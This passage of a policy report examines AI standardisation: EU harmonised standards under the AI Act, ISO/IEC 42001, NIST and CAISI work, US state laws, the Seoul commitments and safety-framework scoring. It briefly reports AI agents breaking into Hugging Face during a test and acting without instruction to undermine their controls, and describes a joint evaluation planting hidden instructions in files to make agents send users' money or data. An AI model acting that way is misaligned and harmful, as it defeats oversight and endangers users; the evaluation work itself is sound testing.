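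The presumption may not extend to Article 17, even though the European Commission asked for this standard specifically to support that article. In its 2025 request, the Commission described the presumption, as the law then stood, as covering Articles 9 to 15. A company relying on EN 18286 might therefore have to argue the point in court, though the Commission could hardly object after publishing the reference.

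The draft of EN 18286 lists ways to satisfy the Act's product requirements other than following harmonised standards, such as using a technical solution that a maker of fall detectors has developed internally. But European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho notes in the opening letter of her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way for a company to demonstrate compliance.

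The presumption can also end. Any member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

### The ten subjects and where they stand

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. Technical documentation is not one of them, so the requested standards, especially the one on quality management, must cover it between them.

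| Subject | Article of the Act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | In development |
| Governance and quality of data sets | 10 | In development |
| Record keeping through logs | 12 | In development |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | In development |
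| Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

The information on the status of the other nine comes from a list that the European Parliament's research service updated in October. Some are probably much further along than others. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a working draft when the quality management draft, EN 18286, went out for enquiry in October 2025, even though EN 18286 takes many of its definitions from prEN 18228, including those of harm and risk.

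Chinese officials announced on 24 November that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality whose development China had led, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. This may make work on data quality look more advanced than it is, because a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission publishes a reference to it, and Europe's standards bodies can adopt an international standard without that step.

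### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays as early as September 2024. In its second request, the Commission accepted that the subject was complex and new and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the request.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of detail, structure and scope, and in how the standards fitted together. The Commission had also judged the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for quality management under the Act because its concept of risk and its objectives differ from the Act's.

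The Act lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plan to do so, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its review. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. This would show companies what the Commission expects, but following it would not give them the presumption of conformity.

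The second request expires on 28 February 2027. Any standard still unfinished by then would presumably need an extension or a new request.

### The fast track of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the final vote. The aim was to have the standards by the end of 2026.

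The objection is that this weakens consensus, which gives private standards much of their legitimacy. A smaller group writes the text, and everyone else sees it only after the main choices have been made. Comments from the enquiry also have much less effect. Suppose a consumer group points out that a robustness test would miss failures that mainly affect elderly people. If the draft has enough support to skip the final vote, JTC 21 will deal with the comment only in the next version. If the Commission publishes a reference to the first version, companies could rely on the faulty test for years.

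CEN-CENELEC reply that the drafting group only speeds up technical work, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that they consulted the EU-funded organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. They also promise to begin the next version immediately after publication. These are real safeguards, and the Commission can refuse to reference a text that ignored a serious comment. But refusing would cause more delay, so the Commission would be under pressure to accept a merely adequate standard.

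EN 18286 provides little evidence of how well the fast track works. It was almost ready for enquiry when the boards met, so it was probably not among the six drafts, and the catalogue records a formal vote on it. The first real evidence will come from the delayed standards.

### Why AI is hard to standardise

A conventional standard describes a test that two laboratories can run on the same product and get the same result. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this is difficult for AI because many systems give different outputs to the same input. Engineers can suppress much of this variation in a laboratory by fixing the software versions and the starting point of the random number generator, but customers will not use the system under those conditions.

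Even without that variation, a simple pass mark causes trouble. Suppose a standard demands 95% accuracy, and a system that is correct in exactly 95% of all possible cases takes a test of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. The typical error in its score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percentage points. About 19 times in 20, the score will be between 93.6% and 96.4%. One honest laboratory could pass the system and another fail it. With 10,000 cases the range shrinks to between about 94.6% and 95.4%, at ten times the effort. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want laboratories to report the uncertainty of each result, and standards to specify how much variation is acceptable.

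The test itself may also be poor. A system can score well on a benchmark by recognising superficial patterns, then perform much worse when the data change slightly. A language model may behave harmfully only after a particular series of requests, or when it has access to certain tools. Bisconti and Galisai recommend families of tests, including deliberate attacks, but these are hard to describe precisely enough for different laboratories to get similar results.

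Other difficulties come from how companies build and sell AI. A provider often depends on badly documented data that someone else collected. It may also update its model every few weeks, and repeating the full assessment each time could cost more than the update is worth. Engineers usually cannot explain a large model's workings well enough to prove from its design that it is safe, so they have to rely on statistics and structured arguments from test results.

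A general standard also cannot set one acceptable error rate for every use, since a rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be disastrous in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define methods and records, and that sector standards add the thresholds. This seems the only workable arrangement, but until the sector standards exist, a provider could fully comply with a general standard and still choose a lax threshold.

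### Value judgements in technical form

Some choices that look technical are decisions about people's rights. Anjinho writes in the opening letter that CEN and CENELEC must make "broader discretionary choices" about how much protection is appropriate.

For example, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for similar jobs through the CV-sorting tool, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women have the required experience. The tool shortlists 90% of the qualified applicants of each sex and nobody else, which makes 360 men and 180 women. The tool passes if the standard compares shortlisting rates among qualified applicants, but it probably fails if the standard compares rates among all applicants, which are 36% for men and 18% for women.

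A statistician can calculate both figures, but statistical expertise does not settle which one should matter in law. That depends partly on why fewer women had the experience, for instance whether earlier employers had turned them away. Who drafts a standard therefore matters, because drafters who specify one of the comparisons take a position on discrimination, and a company that follows the standard may get a legal presumption in its favour.

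### Who sits on the committee

Outsiders cannot properly check the composition of JTC 21. According to the European Commission, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory says large technology companies are overrepresented.

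Both could be right, because a headcount does not measure influence. An employee whose company pays for months of drafting can shape a text more than a volunteer who attends a few meetings. The people labelled "independent" may also include consultants with industry clients. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, argues that large corporations can dominate because the wider consultation is not binding.

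The EU funds four organisations to represent other interests across all standardisation, including AI. The average annual grants are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. Within JTC 21, the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ECOS mostly observes. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and high costs still limit what such organisations can do.

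### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had failed to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The group bases its legal argument on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest justified disclosing the ones requested in that case. The group reasons that if a standard is law, the public should be able to see who wrote it.

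The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes fall outside the 2024 judgment. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which bar members with conflicts of interest, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge.

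CEN and CENELEC pointed out that their internal rules keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate on a standard, but said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI, with a dedicated website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers.

The Commission's point about conflicts of interest is a good reason not to exclude industry, but it does not justify secrecy about who takes part. JTC 21 could disclose which developer an expert works for and still let that expert draft standards. The commercial argument against publishing affiliations is also weak, since nobody would buy fewer standards because the list was public.

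Anjinho was not fully satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also required disclosure of agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally demand more openness.

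In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested how, which gave some support to the complainant's main demand. The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions.

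### No standard yet for general-purpose models

All ten subjects in the Commission's request concern high-risk systems. The standards will help a company show that its power grid controller is robust, or that its CV-screening tool keeps proper logs. They will not specify how to test whether a general-purpose model can help make a biological weapon, or how to secure the model's parameters against theft.

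In May 2026 the European Commission still described the standards in development as focusing specifically on high-risk systems. That does not rule out early preparatory work on general-purpose models, but none of the ten requested standards would give developers of these models a presumption of conformity with the duties on systemic risk. For now, developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with those duties.

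If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the standard would have legal force in about June 2030. Work on general-purpose models could go faster if JTC 21 started from the Code's text, or slower because the tests are even less mature.

A request modelled on the one for high-risk systems would also define "state of the art" in a way poorly suited to frontier risk. In that earlier request, the European Commission defined the term as established good practice, which need not include experimental research. Many methods for detecting deception in a model, or for measuring how much it helps a novice build a weapon, are still experimental, so drafters who followed the definition closely could leave out the most important tests.

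The lack of a standard may be an advantage for now. If a developer followed a weak standard, the AI Office would have to prove that the developer had still breached the Act, which would be difficult with so few established tests. Under the Code, the Office can ask a developer to justify its methods without first having to rebut a presumption of compliance. A standard would be more useful once independent laboratories can test the same model for a dangerous ability and get similar results.

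## International standards from ISO, IEC and national institutes

CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as well as write their own, and some already existed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017, about four years before JTC 21 existed. According to ISO, SC 42 had published 6 standards by December 2020. In June 2026 ISO listed more than 40 published documents and nearly 50 projects in progress. The published documents are all voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

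### How SC 42 makes a standard

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies. In December 2020, it had 31 participating members and 16 observing members. ISO names the American National Standards Institute as the committee's secretariat. A company such as Google has no vote, but its staff can join a working group in a personal capacity through a national body. The European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have liaison status, which lets them contribute to drafts but not vote on them.

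ISO/IEC (2026) set out the general procedure in their directives, though SC 42's parent committee has a supplement that varies some details.

| Stage | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote; at least five must also supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if urgent |
| Working draft | The experts, by consensus | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | The chair, who judges whether members have reached consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for comments on each draft |
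| Enquiry | All national bodies, by vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies, by a final vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC offices | Up to 6 weeks |

To pass the enquiry, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions and votes against that lack technical comments do not count. For example, if participating members vote 20 to 10 in favour and 8 other national bodies all vote yes, the draft just meets the first condition but fails the second, because 10 of the 38 votes (26%) are against it. With two more yes votes, even from countries that took no part in the drafting, it would pass.

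Consensus means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, and the committee's leaders decide whether there is consensus. It does not require unanimity, so a single government or company has no veto, although it can delay the others a lot.

The three votes and one round of comments take at least 8 + 8 + 12 + 6 = 34 weeks, or 38 if the proposal is not urgent. Drafting takes up most of the remaining time. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a full International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

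A committee can shorten the process by skipping the committee draft, and it can skip the final vote if the enquiry succeeds and the text needs no technical changes. It can also publish a Technical Specification, which goes from working draft to a single eight-week vote. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority, and it can be a document that an outside organisation has already written. ISO and IEC could adopt a good set of tests for dangerous capabilities this way within months, if someone had written one that enough countries trusted.

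### Four documents on managing AI

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. According to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the standard covers AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the requirements.

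ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is guidance and sets no requirements. It follows ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, clause by clause and adds advice where AI seems different. It has "no specific guidance" on AI for the principles that risk management should be integrated, structured and customised, but it has more on consulting the people a system affects and on systems that change after release.

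ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is also guidance, and helps an organisation assess how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. The organisation describes the system, its data and the setting in which people will use it, then records likely benefits and harms and what it will do about them.

The fourth document, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the companies that issue 42001 certificates. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) covers auditors' impartiality and competence, how long they should spend on an audit, and how they check on a client after certifying it. It came out in July 2025, 19 months after 42001, so auditors issuing early certificates relied on general rules for auditing management systems.

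### An audit of a frontier developer

Suppose a developer whose newest model can answer advanced questions in biology applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The requirements below come from the Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which reproduces the international text unchanged.

The developer first defines what the management system covers. The developer could include its chatbot and exclude the research division that trains the models, as long as it documents the boundary and has considered its circumstances and legal obligations. Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore read the scope first.

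The auditor then asks for the developer's criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. The developer must have such criteria, but it chooses them itself. For example, it might decide not to release a model if novices using it complete more than 50% of the steps in a laboratory planning test. The auditor looks for the approved policy and for records of the risk assessment. The records should show that the developer considered the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and that its method would give consistent results if repeated.

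Next come the safeguards, which the standard calls controls. The developer compares its own with a list of 38 in an annex and must justify any that it leaves out. The list includes

- requirements that a system must meet before release;
- event logs, at least while the system is in use;
- a process through which staff can report concerns;
- a plan for telling users about incidents.

Managers must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains. The auditor also checks that the developer audits itself and that top management reviews the results.

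Finally, the auditor picks a recent release and reads its records. The model scored 52% on the planning test, and the developer released it anyway without recording an exception, which is a nonconformity. The developer has to deal with the consequences, find the cause and check whether it has happened elsewhere.

If the managers had raised the limit to 60% and written down their reasons a month earlier, the same model could have passed with the same score. It could also have passed with a limit of 90%, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no ceiling on how dangerous a model may be. The auditor has some leverage, since the developer's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. For a company covered by the AI Act, those requirements include Article 55, which has no numerical limit either.

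The audit is still useful because an outsider who samples the records may catch a company ignoring its own rules under commercial pressure, which is a realistic danger. But the auditor reads the results of tests that the developer designed, whereas the Code's outside evaluators test the model themselves. Certificates also normally last three years, with a check about once a year, and a frontier developer may release several models between checks.

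### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. ISO 31000 likewise treats risk as a deviation in either direction from an organisation's objectives. Safety standards and the AI Act use the word only for possible harm. ISO/IEC acknowledge in a note that these different definitions often cause confusion.

The choice of definition can change a decision. Imagine a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost the public €100 billion. The developer is worth €10 billion and cannot lose more than that. The expected losses are

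- for the public, 0.01 × €100 billion = €1 billion;
- for the developer, 0.01 × €10 billion = €100 million.

A safeguard that removed the danger for €300 million would be well worth the price to the public, but a developer that counted only its own losses would not buy it. For the most extreme harms, the gap between the public's loss and the developer's loss grows with the size of the disaster, because the developer's loss stays the same.

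In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, argues against relying on existing international standards, mainly because they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The JRC also wants standards to cover a product's whole life instead of concentrating on the organisation behind it.

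The JRC also objected that guidance such as 23894 cannot support the presumption of conformity, because it sets no requirements for providers, and that existing standards failed to address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. It nevertheless saw useful material in the international work on transparency and robustness and in the established family of information-security standards.

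The criticism about risk is slightly too strong when applied to 42001 alone. The standard requires an organisation to assess the consequences for individuals and societies, and to consider that assessment when it evaluates risks. But it starts from risks that help or hinder the organisation's own AI objectives, and it allows the organisation to adopt the safety definition of risk without requiring it. Developers could therefore get the same certificate whether they used the standard to protect the public or gave the public's losses little weight.

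### Work on testing

Several of SC 42's current projects come closer to frontier risk. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to provide guidance on red teaming, covering how to identify risks and lines of attack and how to plan and carry out the tests. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will build on Part 7 for systems that generate text from written prompts, and will treat safety as one aspect of quality.

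Guidance on the risks of generative AI was still at an early stage in June 2026, having reached the committee draft, and a project on what data an incident report should contain had only just started. Standards on event logs and human oversight were close to publication. SC 42 has already published a specification on the controllability of automated systems, which bears on loss of control. It covers matters such as handing control from a machine to a person, but not models that deceive their testers.

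No title on ISO's list refers to biological weapons, deception or self-replication. The red-teaming guidance could still help with all three, since a sound method for planning an attack on a model is useful whatever the testers are looking for.

### The American framework and its newer drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's four functions are to govern AI by assigning responsibility, map the ways a system could cause harm, measure the risks and then manage them. It covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, which answers part of the JRC's objection.

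The NIST framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, but it advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. The organisation itself decides whether this advice applies, and nobody penalises it for continuing. ISO/IEC 42001 contains nothing as direct.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was formerly the AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. In January 2026, it asked for advice on securing AI agents. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the questions covered agents that read malicious instructions, tampered models, and models that cause harm without an attacker, by pursuing misaligned objectives.

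A month later CAISI launched a standards initiative for agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Much of this is meant to help agents work together and businesses adopt them. Reliable identification would also help investigators trace an agent that had broken into someone's servers.

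In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued the document most relevant to the break-ins of 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes its ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. Under these practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. ExecutiveGov calls the NIST centre CAISSI. This is apparently CAISI, renamed after an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

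These practices apply before release, whereas lawyers dispute whether the AI Act does. But a developer can ignore the practices without breaking any law.

CAISI's work on evaluation is more general. In its draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, CAISI advises evaluators to state what they want to measure and how they will use the result. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI considers such benchmarks suitable for structured tasks with checkable answers, but less suitable for tasks that change or involve people. The guide therefore leaves out trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, which are among the most informative tests for biological risk.

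In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute issued a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, which covers the misuse of powerful models and gives specific advice on chemical, biological and cyber risks. It recommends that developers assess these risks before release and make sure their safeguards are adequate. Like the framework, it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How laws elsewhere use standards

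California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. These duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

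The law does not name a particular standard, so a developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework or both. Unlike 42001, the law defines catastrophic risk, as the risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer still sets its own thresholds for judging whether a model poses such a risk. It can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its published framework, so a standard written into that framework gains some legal force.

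New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The act also relies on published frameworks and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state gives developers that follow a standard an equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity.

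China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Chinese national standards can be recommended or mandatory, and China has already issued a mandatory one for AI, on labelling synthetic content. A mandatory standard covering training and testing would apply to models before release more clearly than the AI Act does. The effect of the new standards will therefore depend heavily on whether the government makes them mandatory and whether they set actual limits.

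### Whether standards can keep pace

According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), 42001 was due in August 2023 and appeared that December, a modest delay. Europe was much slower to adopt it. SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records that Slovenia's standards body published the European version on 7 May 2026, more than 28 months after the original. Adoption did not change the Commission's view that 42001 is unsuitable for quality management under the Act.

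The red-teaming project began on 15 April 2025 and was still at an early drafting stage fourteen months later. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Under the current rules, the project has until April 2028 to reach the approval stage, by which time the models that prompted it will be long out of date.

Other kinds of document have been finished faster. The EU's Code of Practice took about nine months to draft. The American practices on incidents came out roughly three months after the Hugging Face attack, although the White House had recommended work on incident response in July 2025 and NIST had held a workshop in May 2026. In each case, a single public body was in charge and did not need the votes of dozens of countries.

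There is a reasonable case for the slower process. India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, and a flawed safety test would spread in the same way, including to countries without the experts to notice the flaw. Companies that have built their procedures around a test will also resist changes to it. Seeking broad consensus gives outsiders time to object, and it can produce a text that rival governments are willing to use. Chinese and American experts sit on the same committee, which is worth preserving when the two countries agree on little else about AI.

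The slow pace of standard-setting also matters less for some documents than for others. Requirements to keep records, investigate failures and let staff raise concerns will probably make as much sense in 2030 as they did in 2023, but a list of biology questions that separates safe models from dangerous ones may be out of date within a year. Formal standards therefore seem a good place for vocabulary, logs and auditor competence, but a poor place for capability thresholds, at least until the tests change less often.

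The project on incident data may be the most useful of these for frontier risk. The EU, California and New York all require developers to report serious incidents, but their definitions and deadlines differ. If developers reported the same facts in the same format, regulators could compare the reports and spot patterns that no single office would see. Countries could agree on that format without first agreeing on how dangerous a model may be.

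## Agreements among governments and companies, and how far companies keep them

Formal standards so far contain little about the dangerous abilities of frontier models, which governments and developers have addressed more directly in voluntary agreements. None of these agreements is law, but California can now fine a large developer for breaking a published safety framework, the kind of document companies first promised at a summit in Seoul.

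### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the French developer Mistral AI, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. A company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and check how close its models are to them. It must also describe what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

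The promise goes further than EU law in two respects. It clearly covers models that a company has not released, whereas lawyers dispute whether the AI Act does. It also requires companies to make the framework public, while the EU's Code of Practice requires them to give a full copy only to the AI Office.

Each company writes its own thresholds, as under the EU Code. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

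According to the UK government, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. More than two years later, companies still set their own thresholds.

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, including Magic and NVIDIA, which joined after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that promised a framework but did not publish one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung, which also signed in Seoul, are in neither group.

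### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In October 2023, the G7 governments issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Its measures include assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life. At first, there was no common way to check whether developers were following it.

The reporting scheme that began in February 2025 partly fixes this. Each developer fills in a long questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers in full. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records substantive reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, had not submitted one.

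When companies answer the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than twelve frameworks that are each structured differently. But a completed questionnaire shows only that a company was willing to describe its practices, not that those practices are any good.

### The network of government institutes

Governments also wanted to be able to test models themselves. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU endorsed closer scientific cooperation in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched later that year.

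The network of government AI institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's member, lists the others as institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain now coordinates the network. China, which makes the best openly available models, is not a member.

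The new name leaves out "safety", which fits the American position. In February 2026 NIST (2026) said that its AI centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement. The change may matter less than it seems, because the members' joint work was already mainly on testing methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published a best-practice document on running an evaluation, tracking the results and finding faults in the evaluation itself.

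### A joint test of AI agents

The network's third joint exercise, first reported in July 2025, concerned AI agents. Nine members took part, not including the United States. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first strand in detail. The organisers collected 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks, mostly from public test sets, and translated them from English into eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They gave the tasks to two agents, one based on a large proprietary model and the other on a smaller open one. If each agent did every task in all nine languages, there were 2,844 runs (158 × 9 × 2).

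Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. To pass, the agent had to ignore that instruction without refusing the original request. A third group, used only to test for leaks, contained traps. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file, one of which included a password.

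Two other language models then judged each run, and human annotators checked their verdicts. The organisers calculated how often the agents passed and how often a judge disagreed with the humans. The disagreement rate matters because nobody can read thousands of transcripts before every release, so developers increasingly need to know when an automated judge is reliable.

The organisers treated the agents' scores as secondary and learned mostly about method. There were too few public tests for agents, so they had to rewrite chatbot questions as instructions to act. Some existing tests used a language model to imitate the tools an agent would call, but its outputs varied from run to run, so the organisers wrote fixed tools by hand. The tools were harder to translate than the tasks because programmers in different countries mix English with their own language in different ways.

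A headline pass rate for the tasks with traps would mislead, because an agent fails if it does something harmful but also if it cannot operate the tools. Suppose a clumsy agent handles 60 tasks out of 100 safely, causes harm in 15 and gets stuck in 25, while a more skilful one handles 70 safely and causes harm in 30. The skilful agent has the better pass rate but causes harm in twice as many tasks. The organisers recorded the type of each failure, so an analyst can separate harmful failures from the others.

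*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three of the network's published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and annotated results in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues classify its role as carrying out tests that others had designed. This is useful practice for a regulator, but because the office may have to defend its evaluations in court, it will need to design some of its own.

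The exercise was a modest defence against catastrophic harm. Fraud and leaked passwords are mostly everyday harms, and only the cybersecurity part came close to frontier risk. The network has not published another joint exercise since, although agents have improved greatly.

### How the Frontier Model Forum spreads company practice

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Among other things, it identifies practices its members already share and publishes them as guidance for everyone else. The Seoul commitments include taking account of emerging best practice, so this guidance can influence the next round of company frameworks.

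Guidance that the Frontier Model Forum bases on its members' practice will tend to settle on what all of them can accept. Thresholds are an example. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that every framework has them, and describes them as the points at which a model's risks call for "deeper inspection" and sometimes for stronger safeguards. This is softer than the Seoul text, which uses a threshold to mark a risk that would be intolerable.

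The Forum also runs an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It covers only risks to national security and public safety, including biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. In February 2026 the Forum said that members had successfully shared such information, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the Forum did not name the firms or the kinds of incident involved. The arrangement could be valuable, since a competitor may be the first to need a warning, but outsiders can check very little of it.

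### Scoring what the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored from 0% to 100%, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

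Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, and the researchers call it aspirational. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing anything new.

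The weakest areas include some that matter most for frontier risk:

- the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%;
- no company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had listed before;
- every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate;
- no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that.

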